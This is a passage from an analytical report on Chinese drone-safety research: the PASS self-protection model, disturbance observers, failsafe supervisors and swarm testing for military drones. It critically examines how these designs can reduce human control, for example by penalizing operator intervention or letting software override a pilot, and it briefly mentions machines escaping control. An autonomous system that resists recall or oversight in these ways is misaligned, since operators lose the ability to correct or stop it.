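The link between PASS and the grades is also unclear. Pan and colleagues say that rounding PASS gives the grade, but PASS is a cost, so lower should be better, while A5 is the highest grade. In the invented example with ϱ at 0.25, the drone with the map scores 1.8, which rounds to 2. Without the map, the same drone has to rely on its operator and scores 3.4, which rounds to 3. Read literally, the rounding rule gives the less capable drone the higher grade. PASS also rises as engineers add cases to the list, even if the drone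 stays the same. The paper doesn't provide the conversion from PASS to grade that it would need.

### Does self-protection weaken human control?

The penalty h grows with human intervention, whatever its purpose. It is reasonable to count it against the drone when an operator has to correct poor navigation. But the model also penalizes the drone when an officer sees civilians near the radar truck and calls it back. A designer trying to improve the score would therefore have a reason to give people fewer chances to intervene.

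In the paper, Pan and colleagues use 自主可控 in two senses. When they complain that a few Western countries hold most of the core AI hardware and development platforms, the phrase has its usual supply-chain sense. In the heading over the grades, it means that the drone can control itself, with little or no human intervention, when a danger appears. Neither sense refers to people controlling the drone.

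A drone that defends itself against hijackers must decide which orders are genuine. If a recall order arrives over a damaged link, the drone might mistake it for a forgery and carry on. Authentication, which verifies who sent a message, would resolve many such cases, but Pan and colleagues note that drone communication protocols commonly lack it. They don't say what the drone should do when it can't tell whether an order is genuine. A cautious designer might have the drone obey any order to stop, but an enemy could then stop it with a forged order.

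Pan and colleagues' definition requires the drone to pose no threat to people on the ground, and each grade mentions avoiding or reducing harm to people and the environment. But the only explicit limits in the PASS formula concern equipment. Harm to bystanders could be included in the evaluation function μ, whose contents they leave open. Unless engineers give such harm a heavy penalty in μ or forbid it outright, the plan that scores best might put a village at risk to save the aircraft.

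The conflict with human control is narrow, because the grades concern threats to the drone's safety and contain no rule for choosing or attacking targets. A drone could resist jamming at grade A5 and still need an officer's approval to fire. But self-protection and attack may be hard to separate in combat, because A4 and A5 include "confrontation" (对抗) with a threat, and the paper doesn't specify whether this could involve weapons.

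Self-protection can even preserve human control. Pan and colleagues cite Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, which they attribute to false satellite signals. A drone that had rejected those signals would have stayed under its operators' control. They also describe a method from Johansson and colleagues, in which a jammed drone learns to find its own way to a place where it can reconnect with its ground station, so that a person can resume control.

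Self-protection is a useful backup once jamming has cut the link and operators can no longer step in, but that doesn't justify penalizing human intervention while the link works. PASS could penalize routine help but exempt supervision, vetoes and recall, which would remove much of the conflict.

A drone can earn the model's highest grade, A5, and still be out of control under Li Qiang's definition in the CISS glossary, because nobody can stop it once it has lost its link, however well it defends itself. Only A3 expressly provides for an operator to take over when the drone fails.

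### No flight results

Pan and colleagues report no flights or simulations, and they don't calculate PASS for any real aircraft. Their only numerical example of resource use is a plan that occupies all three of a drone's sensors, and they call that plan clearly not optimal. They describe the design as an ideal or theoretical framework that engineers could introduce in stages.

Filling the prior matrix would take a great deal of testing. Pan and colleagues argue that threats interact, so engineers could not safely test each one alone and add up the results. Twenty threats would form 190 pairs, and testing each pair at five levels of autonomy would mean 950 combinations. Flight records would help with common faults but contain few examples of new attacks.

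Pan and colleagues acknowledge several of these difficulties at the end of the paper, including combining different kinds of data into one picture, judging danger with incomplete information, and responding quickly without creating a new problem elsewhere. They say the framework should be judged by whether it solves real engineering problems, but it has not yet been tested that way.

### Civilian grants and a battlefield motive

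The paper lists two grants, both from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, and its abstract mentions the healthy growth of the drone industry. The same two grants are among those listed in Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), *A survey on cybersecurity attacks and defenses for unmanned aerial systems*, which members of the group wrote with researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Li Yang's personal homepage lists laboratories for information fusion, drone information security and the security control of intelligent equipment, none of which has "defense" in its English name.

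Pan and colleagues write that cooperation across land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum and networks can support new ways of fighting, including "mosaic warfare," an American concept in which many small units combine in changing patterns. They say the aim is to gain an asymmetric advantage and deal with great-power competition.

The researchers' main fear is that AI will fail in combat. They warn that its performance would fall sharply under attack on a real battlefield, or even under economic and diplomatic pressure. They point to American research on camouflage that could make an enemy's AI mistake a tank for a car. Airfields and aircraft carriers often take up only a few pixels in drone and satellite images, so small changes can defeat recognition. Bresnick found the same worry about robustness in the Chinese defense literature. The researchers' argument doesn't involve machines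 turning against their operators, although they do want to prevent an enemy from taking one over.

### Later work

The full model has had limited uptake, and the university's record of the paper lists six Scopus citations. Related research has focused on smaller parts of the problem, where results are easier to measure.

Pan Quan and Lyu Yang, who co-authored the 2023 model, also contributed to two papers on attacks against a drone's control system. *Attack Detection and Security Control for UAVs Against Attacks on Desired Trajectory* addresses interference with the path a drone is supposed to follow. *Adaptive observer-based attack estimation and event-triggered security control for UAVs* uses an observer, software that infers what it can't measure directly, to estimate an attack. Event-triggered control then updates the drone's commands only when conditions call for it, which can reduce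 communication.

Other researchers at the university developed *DPAD* (2025), a defense for AI models that make numerical predictions for drones. It estimates how strongly an attacker has altered the input, then selects either a specialized defensive model or the original one. On a drone-delivery dataset, it cut prediction errors under mixed attacks by about 80 percent and took 2.744 milliseconds per sample. This is stronger evidence than Pan and colleagues offer for their model, but it covers one kind of threat and comes from a dataset rather than a drone attacked in flight.

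Reviews from other institutions also consider several kinds of danger together. *AI-Driven Safety and Security for UAVs* (2025), from Beijing Institute of Technology, covers physical and network threats to drones used in logistics, farming and emergencies. *Overview of intelligent obstacle avoidance decision-making and safety control technologies* (Chen, Zhen and Jiang, 2026) surveys ways to avoid obstacles and keep control when satellite signals fail or the aircraft meets disturbances. It focuses on low-altitude flight, which China has promoted as a civilian industry since 2023.

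In that civilian setting, some researchers rely on systems outside the aircraft for safety. *基于低空智能网联体系的低空安全管控科学问题与展望* (Zhang Xuejun and colleagues, 2026) gives a central role to a network that connects aircraft with ground infrastructure and traffic-management services. Pan and colleagues would count much of that support as dependence. Such dependence may be worthwhile for a delivery drone over a city, because the network can warn it of other aircraft and the authorities can direct it, but a military drone can't assume that the network will survive.

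## Preventing failure in a single aircraft: two methods from Beihang University

A drone that has lost its network still has to cope with wind, worn motors and a draining battery. Two teams at Beijing's Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, have published methods for handling these problems. Guo Lei's team works on flight software that estimates the forces pushing an aircraft off course and counters them. Quan Quan's team works on failsafe logic, the rules that determine when a damaged drone should give up its mission and fly home or land. Both methods support mathematical proofs, unlike the PASS model from Northwestern Polytechnical University.

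### Why figures from past flights can mislead

Engineers use uncertainty quantification to estimate how much a system's behavior may vary. For a drone, they might simulate thousands of flights with different winds, loads and sensor errors, and record how far each one strays from its path. They usually do this offline, before the flight. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic closed-loop uncertainty quantification theory with intelligent unmanned systems applications*, argue that these offline estimates are a poor guide once a controller reacts to what it measures.

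Suppose a drone is meant to hover in a wind of 5 meters per second, but its controller is so slow that the drone drifts downwind at 2 meters per second. The air then passes it at only 3 meters per second. If the wind force grows with the square of that speed, the force on the drone is 36 percent of what it would be if the drone stayed in place. If an engineer records these flights and then installs a controller that holds the drone in place, the same wind will push on the same drone with nearly three times the recorded force.

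Jia, Wang and colleagues, most of them also at Beihang, describe this problem and a circular argument that comes with it in *Learning-based Observer for Coupled Disturbance* (2024). Many stability proofs assume that the disturbance stays below some limit. But if the disturbance depends on the drone's own speed, the limit holds only while the speed stays within bounds, which is what the engineer set out to prove.

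Disturbances can also affect one another. *Composite Disturbance Filtering* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone with aging motors. Strong wind makes the motors work harder, so they wear out faster. Weaker motors change the drone's attitude and position, which changes the wind force on it. An engineer who studied wind and wear separately would miss this interaction.

### Sorting the disturbances

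Guo and his co-authors therefore want the drone to keep measuring its uncertainty as it flies. They call this dynamic closed-loop uncertainty quantification, and it starts with a description of everything that may disturb the aircraft. Older methods often lump these disturbances into one unknown force, which is simple but makes the software treat a regular, predictable vibration like random noise.

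The team distinguishes three mathematical types of disturbance:

- **Dynamic disturbances** follow a partly known pattern, as air resistance does, so software can estimate them and predict how they will develop.
- **Random disturbances**, such as sensor noise, have statistics but no predictable next value.
- **Bounded disturbances** are ones whose pattern and statistics are unknown, though engineers can put a limit on their size.

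How a disturbance enters the system also matters. A gust adds a force, while a worn motor multiplies every command, for example by delivering 90 percent of the commanded thrust. Other disturbances are hidden in the model itself, such as a wrong figure for sensor noise.

Some disturbances are hard to tell apart using an aircraft's own sensors. A drone that sinks may have a weak motor or a heavy load, and hovering may not show which. Guo and colleagues ask engineers to calculate whether the sensors can distinguish two disturbances. If they can't, the drone can make a small deliberate movement, within its safety limits, and measure its response. *Refined Anti-disturbance Control* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Guo's team, reports that this technique reduced both false alarms and missed faults when used to distinguish motor faults from uncertain loads.

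### Estimating a gust

The main tool is the disturbance observer, which infers a force from its effect on the aircraft's motion. It is neither Chinese nor military in origin, and *Disturbance observer-based control and related methods* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2016), an overview that Guo co-wrote, describes four decades of its use in industry.

A simple version considers sideways motion in one direction:

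m · dv/dt = u + d

Here m is the drone's mass, v is its sideways speed, u is the sideways force from its rotors and d is the unknown force of the wind. The software knows m and u and measures v. It keeps an internal variable z and calculates an estimate of the wind force, d̂, from two equations:

d̂ = z + L · m · v

dz/dt = −L · (u + d̂)

L is a number that the engineer chooses to set how quickly the observer reacts. Combining the three equations gives a simple result:

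dd̂/dt = L · (d − d̂)

The estimate always moves toward the true force, and it moves faster when the error is larger. If the wind force is constant, the error after t seconds is exp(−L·t) times its initial value. If the wind force changes by up to γ newtons per second, the error eventually settles at no more than γ/L.

The following example uses invented numbers. A 1.5-kilogram drone is hovering when a steady gust starts to push it with 1.5 newtons of force. L is 4 per second. The last column shows what happens if the rotors push back with exactly the estimated force and the drone makes no other correction.

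| Time after the gust starts | Estimated wind force | Error | Drift speed with no response | Drift speed with the estimate canceled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 N | 1.50 N | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 0.95 N | 0.55 N | 0.25 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.30 N | 0.20 N | 0.50 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.47 N | 0.03 N | 1.00 m/s | 0.25 m/s |

After a second, the observer has estimated almost all of the force. The drone still has the speed it picked up in the meantime, so its ordinary position controller has to bring it back. Real observers behave roughly like this. In *Fixed-time Disturbance Observer-Based MPC Robust Trajectory Tracking Control of Quadrotor* (2024), researchers hovered a four-rotor drone in front of an electric fan producing a wind of about 5 meters per second, and a more elaborate observer quickly estimated the force when the fan came on.

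A larger L makes the observer faster but also more sensitive to sensor noise. If the wind force rises by 2 newtons per second, the estimate lags by 0.5 newtons when L is 4 and by 0.1 newtons when L is 20. But the estimate contains the term L·m·v, so a sudden error of 0.05 meters per second in the speed reading shifts it by 0.3 newtons when L is 4 and by 1.5 newtons when L is 20. The drone would then react to sensor noise as strongly as to the gust. Guo's team therefore combines an observer for the predictable disturbances with a separate filter for the random or bounded ones.

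The simple version also depends on a correct model. If the drone carries a load that the model leaves out, the observer counts part of the drone's inertia as wind whenever the drone accelerates. In the first equation, the rotors can push sideways immediately, while a real four-rotor drone has to tilt first. According to Su, Chen and Yang, who compared observer designs, one traditional kind can handle only disturbances that act through the same channel as the controls.

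Jia and colleagues propose a way to avoid the circular argument. They split the disturbance into a part that depends on the drone's own motion and a part that depends on outside conditions. The software learns the fixed relationship between them from earlier flights and estimates the changing part during flight. Their proof doesn't require a limit on the disturbance in advance, but it assumes that outside conditions change smoothly in a strict mathematical sense, so it doesn't cover a gust that starts abruptly.

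### Cancel, suppress, use or replan

Once the software has an estimate, it can cancel the predictable part of the disturbance with an opposite force. The controller can only limit the effects of the rest. Guo and colleagues add that some disturbances are worth keeping. Air resistance, for example, slows a drone and so damps the swings that occur when the drone corrects its course. Xie and colleagues report that using this effect improved a drone's path-tracking accuracy by 16.9 percent without extra energy. In a satellite alignment problem, a similar approach improved steady-state accuracy by 91.64 percent and cut energy use by 71.69 percent.

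Xie and colleagues point out two drawbacks of canceling every disturbance. Fighting strong wind drains the battery, and constant corrections wear out the motors. Full cancellation can also be impossible. If worn motors leave the drone in the example with only 1 newton of sideways force, it accelerates downwind even though the observer still estimates the 1.5-newton gust correctly.

The part of the software that sets goals then has to change the plan, for example by choosing a slower speed, a sheltered route or a closer place to land. Guo and colleagues describe calculating a safe flight envelope (the range of motion the damaged aircraft can still manage) and giving the controller only commands that stay inside it. Most traditional designs try to keep performance the same whatever happens, and the team's main criticism is that this can require performance the hardware can't deliver.

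Xie and colleagues also give the example of a spacecraft that turns by speeding up heavy wheels. If the wheels have to resist the pressure of sunlight for too long, they reach their limit. Pointing errors then build up, and the spacecraft may go into 失控 ("loss of control"), used here in the aerospace sense that it can no longer hold its attitude.

Deciding when to replan requires a measure of how well the drone can handle a disturbance. Guo and colleagues propose a score with three weighted terms. One reflects how well the sensors reveal a dynamic disturbance and whether the controls act through the same channel as the disturbance. Another is the ratio of the error caused by a bounded disturbance to the disturbance itself, and the last reflects how much the measurements reveal about random noise. As printed, the formula adds all three, although the ratio should be small and the other two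 terms large. Unless the ratio's weight is negative, which the paper doesn't suggest, an aircraft can score higher for suppressing disturbances badly. Xie and colleagues' version has the same problem.

### What "safe, green, immune" means

Guo and colleagues say the aim of this work is "safe, green, immune" unmanned systems. Guo, Bao Weimin and others had defined these terms in *Survival intelligence and safety, immunity and green control technologies for unmanned systems* (2022). "Safe" means that the aircraft keeps flying properly despite disturbances and faults. "Green" means saving energy, time, effort and computing, and has little to do with the environment. "Immune" means that the system senses threats, regulates itself and learns when it faces an opponent, much as an animal's body learns to fight an infection.

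By June 2026, the goal in *Intelligent systems engineering theory for complex dynamical systems with composite disturbances/uncertainties* had become "safety, green, and evolution." The paper calls for systems that learn while operating and keep learning throughout their lives. This makes a drone more adaptable but harder to verify, because if its estimates change after a test, the test no longer describes the current software. The 2025 paper calls for the drone to test itself in flight for this reason, but it doesn't assign anyone to approve what the drone has learned.

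### Three cases and few numbers

The 2025 paper is a review, and it illustrates the theory with three cases from the team's earlier work:

- **A robot arm touching a surface.** The software estimates the contact force without a force sensor, although the stiffness of the surface is unknown and the joints have friction. In experiments it was clearly more accurate than two standard observers.
- **A gyroscope that turns spacecraft.** The team modeled 12 disturbances, including an unbalanced rotor, friction and errors in the gears. It used one observer for the periodic disturbances and another for the remainder.
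- **A drone with rotors.** In flight tests, the method that uses air resistance followed a path more accurately than four standard methods. In other experiments, a drone under deliberate attack flew more safely when it detected the attack quickly and replanned.

The paper gives hardly any performance figures for these cases, so readers must look in the original articles. The comparisons also come from the team that developed the methods. Still, the evidence is much better than for the PASS model, because the researchers built the systems and flew some of them.

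The proofs cover individual parts of the process, such as an observer whose error shrinks to zero or stays within a limit, but no single proof covers everything from description to replanning. They hold if the equations describe the aircraft well enough and the disturbance is of the assumed type.

### Failsafe rules that a computer can check

An observer can't help much when the radio link is dead or the battery is nearly empty, so the drone then needs a rule for what to do. In *Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory*, Quan, Zhao and colleagues (2017) say that commercial autopilots have many such rules but that engineers wrote them mainly from experience. Rules written this way may contradict one another or leave the drone with no permitted action.

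Quan's team uses a theory that Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, originally for systems such as factories. Wonham, of the University of Toronto, co-authored the paper. The theory describes a machine as a sequence of events, without modeling speeds or forces.

An event is something that happens at a particular moment, such as the failure of a link or a switch to landing mode. An automaton is a map of the machine's possible states and of the events that take it from one state to another. It has five parts:

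G = (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, Qₘ)

Q is the set of states and Σ is the set of events. The function δ gives the next state after each event, q₀ is the starting state, and Qₘ contains the states the designer has marked as acceptable final states. L(G) is the set of all event sequences the machine can physically produce.

A supervisor is a program that monitors the events and blocks some of them. The theory divides events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can block, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. For example, the supervisor can block a switch to landing mode, but it can't stop the battery from running down.

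The designer writes down which sequences are allowed. Let K be this set, and let K̄ contain every sequence in K together with all its beginnings. K is controllable if the following holds for every sequence s in K̄ and every uncontrollable event σ:

if sσ is in L(G), then sσ is in K̄

If the drone has followed the rules so far and an event occurs that the supervisor can't block, the drone must still be within the rules.

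### A lost link and a low battery

For example, a simplified drone can take off, return home or land where it is. The supervisor can block each of these actions, but it can't prevent a link failure or keep the battery from becoming too low for the flight home.

Suppose the designer requires that a drone always return home after losing its link. The drone takes off, loses its link and turns back, but on the way its battery becomes too low to reach home. This event breaks the requirement and the supervisor couldn't block it, so the requirement fails the test for controllability.

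The synthesis software then finds the largest part of the requirement that it can enforce. It can't block the battery event, so it blocks the return flight that led to it. This leaves a drone without a link with no permitted action. The software can't block the link failure either, so it blocks takeoff, because only a drone that stays on the ground is certain to obey the rule.

An exception solves the problem by letting the drone land at once if its battery can't last until it gets home. With this exception, the supervisor works as follows when the sensors are healthy.

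| Event in flight | Can the supervisor block it? | What it allows next |
|---|---|---|
| The radio link fails | No | Return home |
| The battery is low but can still reach home | No | Return home |
| The battery can no longer reach home | No | Land at once |

Quan and colleagues have similar rules. A drone that loses its link should return if its sensors and motors are healthy, and otherwise land. A drone with a low battery should return if it can, and otherwise land. In the team's first version, written in words, these rules conflict when a healthy drone has lost its link and doesn't have enough battery to get home. It should return under the link rule, which doesn't take the battery into account, but land under the battery rule. Under another rule, a drone already on its way home should land once its battery can't last the trip.

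The method is good at finding such conflicts, which people easily overlook. In one trial, the team added a rule that let the pilot order the drone home without a battery check. This contradicted an existing rule, and the resulting supervisor was blocking, meaning the drone could reach a state from which no marked state was reachable. In the other trials, the team produced the same fault by deleting three battery-related transitions from one rule and by adding a rule that required a different mode from an existing one.

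A supervisor that passes the check is nonblocking, which means the drone can always still reach a marked state. It isn't guaranteed to reach one, or to do so within a set time. In this form, the theory models the order of events but not the time between them, so it can be used to prove that a lost link leads to a return flight, but not that the drone turns within ten seconds.

### The full supervisor

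The complete design has eight flight modes and 37 events. Eight of the events are the pilot's actions, eight are mode changes by the autopilot, and 21 report the condition of the aircraft. The team wrote 25 formal rules, from which the software calculated a supervisor with 784 states and 1,554 transitions, too many for anyone to check reliably by eye. The drone's program looks up the next state in a table, perhaps once a second.

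Quan and colleagues use "correct" to mean that the supervisor satisfies the stated requirements, though they note it could also mean that the drone survives every possible problem. The proof therefore depends on which requirements the designer chooses. Landing after a lost link might hand the radar-hunting drone to the enemy, so a military designer could require it to continue the attack instead. The software would also produce a supervisor for that rule, and it would be correct by the same definition.

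Some of the rules let the software override the pilot. If the pilot orders the drone home while the compass is faulty, the drone stays in normal flight. If the pilot tries to stop an automatic landing when the battery is too low, the landing continues. These precautions are sensible for a civilian drone, but they show that provably correct software can reduce human control.

The team classes the pilot's actions as controllable events, which is odd because software can ignore a switch but can't stop a person from moving it. A supervisor that relied on blocking the switch would break the principle behind the theory. The team's supervisor seems to act only by choosing among the autopilot's mode changes, so the classification probably does no harm.

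A more serious assumption is that the health checks work. The supervisor responds to the event "the check result of GPS is healthy," but a convincing false satellite signal could pass that check. The drone would then fly to the wrong place while still following its rules. The design covers broken parts and lost connections, but not deliberate attacks.

The team tested the supervisor only in a flight simulator, under normal flight, sensor faults and a lost link. A journal version (Quan, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) followed three years later. Quan's group has since worked on the physical side of failure. *An input-dependent safety measure and fail-safe strategy for multicopters* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents a real-time measure of how close a drone is to a loss-of-control accident, again in the aerospace sense. *Analysis of a uniform passive fault-tolerant control method for multicopters*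 (Ke, Cai and Quan, 2024) studies controllers that cope with a fault without first detecting it, which would make a drone less dependent on its health checks.

### Who paid for the work, and why

Guo and colleagues declare three grants, all from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. The defense connection appears in the affiliations and the text. Bao Weimin belongs to the science and technology commission of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, which makes the CH-4. Guo and colleagues call testing unmanned equipment a key step in making missions such as unmanned warfare succeed, and say that current offline tests fall short, especially for military confrontation. They also cite an earlier article on missile control that Guo co-wrote.

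Xie and colleagues also list only civilian funds. They want unmanned systems that can survive in intense confrontation and "defeat natural enemies." Guo's team worries about an aircraft failing because the real world, or an opponent, differs from what its designers expected, and the remedy is nearly always more autonomy.

The paper by Quan and colleagues is less clearly defense research. They declare no funding, and the paper's only clear link to defense is Beihang itself. They mention military surveillance as one use of such drones, along with rescue, parcel delivery and farming, and they derive their requirements from what commercial customers need. They want to prevent crashes that could injure or kill people, and they distrust rules that engineers have built from experience.

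### Why the proofs don't reach target recognition

A disturbance observer can correct its errors because they show up in the drone's motion. If it underestimates a gust, the drone moves unexpectedly, and the observer improves its estimate within a fraction of a second.

This works even if part of the observer is a neural network. In *Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognize disturbances from a short stretch of recent flight data. Such networks can become much less accurate in conditions they weren't trained on, so the researchers continuously correct theirs using the drone's measured motion. They prove that the learning error and the error in the estimated disturbance converge, and they tested the method in flight with several rapidly changing disturbances.

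Target recognition has no comparable correction. If the radar-hunting drone mistakes a bus for a radar truck, it still flies smoothly and the forces on it still match the model. Nothing on board reveals the mistake, which may become apparent only after the strike. Engineers also can't write an equation for what a radar truck looks like, as they can for the effect of a force on a mass.

The supervisor has a similar limit. A designer could add the event "target recognized" and prove that the drone never fires before it occurs, but the proof would assume that the recognition software is correct.

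The same method could, however, enforce a human decision. The designer could make "fire" a controllable event and have the supervisor block it until an officer has approved the strike. That guarantee would hold even if the recognition software was poor, as long as the weapon had no other way to fire and the approval was genuine. Quan and colleagues' 25 rules include no such requirement, because they cover only arming the motors and choosing a flight mode.

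## How Chinese researchers propose to test swarms

Quan's supervisor can guarantee how one drone responds to a low battery, but not what a hundred such drones will do together. Engineers use the word "emergence" for group behavior that arises from interaction and that nobody can predict by studying one member. Swarm designers usually want emergence, but it can produce dangerous behavior as well as useful behavior. In *Review on Evaluation and Theoretical Methods of Unmanned Swarm Test*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2020) at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an write that the basic aim of a swarm is to produce abilities its members lack. They also recognize that this takes swarms well beyond what traditional weapons testing can handle.

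### Why testing each drone is not enough

Suppose several drones are hunting the radar truck, and each may attack when it has three reports of the truck's position. One drone mistakes a bus for the truck and tells two neighbors, which pass the report on as their own. A fourth drone counts three reports and attacks the bus.

One drone's mistake can produce three mistaken reports if its neighbors repeat it. If each drone mistakes a bus for a radar truck once in 100 times, the risk of three mistaken reports is therefore closer to 1 in 100. Testers who examined the drones separately might expect 1 in a million. No test of a single drone would reveal the higher risk, because a drone flying alone has no neighbors to repeat its report.

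The fault also depends on which drones can communicate with one another. A swarm of 100 drones has 4,950 pairs, and if each pair is either connected or not, the number of possible networks has nearly 1,500 digits. Links break and re-form constantly as the drones move. Liang and colleagues add that swarms are very sensitive to communication delays, so a network that should work in theory may still fail if messages arrive late.

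The environment further multiplies the number of cases to test. Ten conditions, such as wind, light and jamming, with five levels each, give almost 10 million combinations. If the drones run machine-learning software, engineers also can't trace every input to its output. Liang and colleagues take much of this analysis from a Chinese account of American military testing, including the concern that swarm members will cooperate, compete and learn from one another in ways that existing tests can't assess.

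Later work suggests that the problem remains. Guo, Liu and colleagues point out in *A multi-agent-based short-cycle reliability evolution model for unmanned swarm systems* (2026) that most reliability research still deals with single vehicles or components. Wang, Zhang and colleagues write in *Research on Theoretical Framework of Simulative Experiment Evalution for Intelligent Unmanned Swarm* (2024) that swarm experiments can't be repeated exactly and that their results don't generalize.

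### Thirty thousand clean trials

Some of the Chinese experts Bresnick studied complain that no evaluation of an autonomous weapon is ever complete. A short calculation shows how far from complete it may be. If a swarm fails dangerously with probability p on each mission, and the missions are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. The bound is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

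| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

At ten trials a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years and, with 100 drones in the swarm, 3 million flights. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even then, the standard would not be very strict, because a swarm that fails once in 10,000 missions has almost a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000.

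The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the missions the swarm will fly in war. Repeated flights over the same range in the same weather provide less evidence than the same number of flights in varied conditions. Strictly speaking, engineers have to start counting trials again whenever they change the software, unless they can show that the change doesn't affect the results.

Cost already constrains far smaller programs. In *基于任务可靠性的无人集群作战试验方案设计*, Wang Jingyu, Jiang Ping and colleagues (2025) treat the design of a swarm trial as a compromise between cost and "mission reliability." The researchers, most of them from the National University of Defense Technology, model reconnaissance missions, strikes and combinations of the two, then use an optimization algorithm to find the plans for which no alternative is both cheaper and more reliable. This helps a test range spend its money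 well, but the reliability measure covers only whether a strike succeeds, not whether it harms anyone else.

### Risks inside the swarm and outside it

Shi and colleagues, including Chen Jie, begin with the kinds of harm that testing should prevent. They distinguish "endogenous" risks, which lie within the cooperating systems, from "derivative" risks, which the systems create for their surroundings. In the example, the repeated false report is an endogenous risk and the danger to the bus passengers is a derivative one.

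They discuss endogenous risks in three areas and suggest a remedy for each:

- **Communication.** An enemy may cut the links, read the messages or take control. The remedies are encryption and identity checks in both directions, so that drones and headquarters can each confirm who is sending.
- **Collective decisions.** The software may choose badly, or learn in a direction nobody wanted. Engineers should add imaginary enemies to its training.
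- **Architecture.** The swarm may lack the sensors or computing power for its task, or may fall apart after losing members. A network of clusters in several layers would let it reorganize.

Identity checks would not save the bus, because all the false reports come from genuine members of the swarm. Training against imaginary enemies might not help either, because the example has no enemy.

Shi and colleagues' main proposal for testing is a national verification platform shared by government, industry, universities and research institutes. It would be used to test whether a swarm's cooperative control is reliable, its exchange of sensor data can be trusted and its learning stays controllable. They also want an index that estimates the likely harm from derivative risks, which include accidents, crime, unemployment and deaths caused by misjudgment in war. The index would sort the harm into levels,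 with standards and countermeasures for each, and a special committee would supervise the work.

The article covers a wide range of harms but doesn't turn them into tests. Shi and colleagues report no trials, set no pass mark, and ask others to build the index of risks. They say the index is needed because the existing system for assessing the safety of drone groups is incomplete and outside interference has caused drone displays to fail.

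The researchers also consider the possibility that machines that think for themselves may eventually escape human control. They call this harm "only a distant assumption" with current technology. They propose teaching such systems cooperation and altruism early in their learning, but don't explain how a tester would tell whether a swarm had learned either.

### Network, algorithms and capability

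Liang and colleagues come closer to a test plan. They exclude single drones because methods for testing these already exist. They divide a swarm trial into tests of the network, the algorithms and the capability of the whole group. Their definition requires a swarm's behavior to be measurable, controllable and usable.

For the network, they ask how well the swarm would stay connected if an enemy shot down its most important members. They first give each drone i a share of the total influence:

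Sᵢ = (k₁dᵢ + k₂eᵢ) / Σⱼ (k₁dⱼ + k₂eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the number of drones it is linked to, and eᵢ is the fraction of the network's efficiency that would disappear with it. Experts choose the weights k₁ and k₂. The swarm's score is the entropy of these shares:

D = −Σᵢ Sᵢ ln Sᵢ

The score is highest when every drone has equal influence. Four drones linked in a ring score ln 4, or 1.39. If one drone instead serves as a hub for the other three, and influence depends only on the number of links, the score falls to 1.24. Shooting down the hub would isolate all the survivors, while shooting down any drone in the ring would leave the other three connected in a line.

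The team tested the measure by simulating two swarms of 100 drones in random positions, with links between drones that were close enough to each other. The swarms scored 4.4094 and 4.4863, against a maximum of 4.6052. The team then removed drones, either at random or starting with the most influential. In both cases, the swarm with the higher score kept the larger connected group. Removing the most influential drones first broke up both swarms much faster than removing drones at random.

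Two networks are a small sample, and the entropy measures only how evenly influence is spread. Four drones split into two separate pairs score 1.39, the same as the ring, because every drone is equally important. The score therefore can't show whether the swarm is connected. It also doesn't account for the safety risk that a false report can spread more easily through a well-connected swarm.

For the algorithms, the team sets out four steps:

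1. Choose indicators for a specific combat mission.
2. Build a dataset from real scenes that people have labeled and simulated scenes that a computer has labeled.
3. Run the algorithm in simulation under a wide range of conditions, including extreme ones.
4. Try it in a realistic combat trial to learn when it works and when it doesn't.

Liang and colleagues want testers to find the inputs that make an algorithm fail, and this is the part of their plan most relevant to safety. They also want to know how explainable the algorithm is, and whether an enemy could take control of the system. However, the formula they develop for scoring a swarm's search for targets contains none of this. Written as a sum over the drones, it is:

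E = Σ ∫₀ᵀ |p(t) − g|² · |p(0) − g|² · (m·t)/(T·S·N) · (C/C*) dt

A drone starts at p(0), is at p(t) at time t, and has to search the point g. The swarm has m drones. T is the length of the search, S is the area, and N is the number of targets. C is the total distance flown, and C* is the shortest possible total distance. A lower score is better.

Drones score better under the formula when they reach their search points quickly by short routes. If the direct route to a search point crosses a crowded stadium and a route around it is 20 percent longer, the last factor alone makes the safer route score 20 percent worse. The formula has no term for collisions, forbidden areas or mistaken targets. Liang and colleagues don't calculate the score for any algorithm, and C* is often very hard to find for a large search.

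The capability test measures the swarm as a whole rather than adding up the scores of individual drones. Testers should run it against an active opponent because a swarm's abilities change as the fight develops. In the team's example, radars spread over several drones search for stealth aircraft. The team's calculations suggest that one transmitter works well with four receivers, a useful emergent effect that a test of a single radar could not reveal. A whole-swarm trial might also expose the false report, but only if the testers put a bus on the range and recorded what happened to it.

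In 2020 Liang and colleagues thought China was well behind the United States. They found no established Chinese theory of swarm testing, hardly any standards, no common test environment and no accepted way to measure cooperative combat ability. Research groups were building separate demonstration systems that often duplicated one another. Some of this has since changed, at least formally. In September 2025 a Chinese professional society published a standard for verification testing of cooperating unmanned systems.

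Liang and colleagues open their article with the race to lead in military technology. They complain of the "savage growth" of swarm technology, but they propose testing to turn swarms into fighting power.

### Seventy-odd metrics

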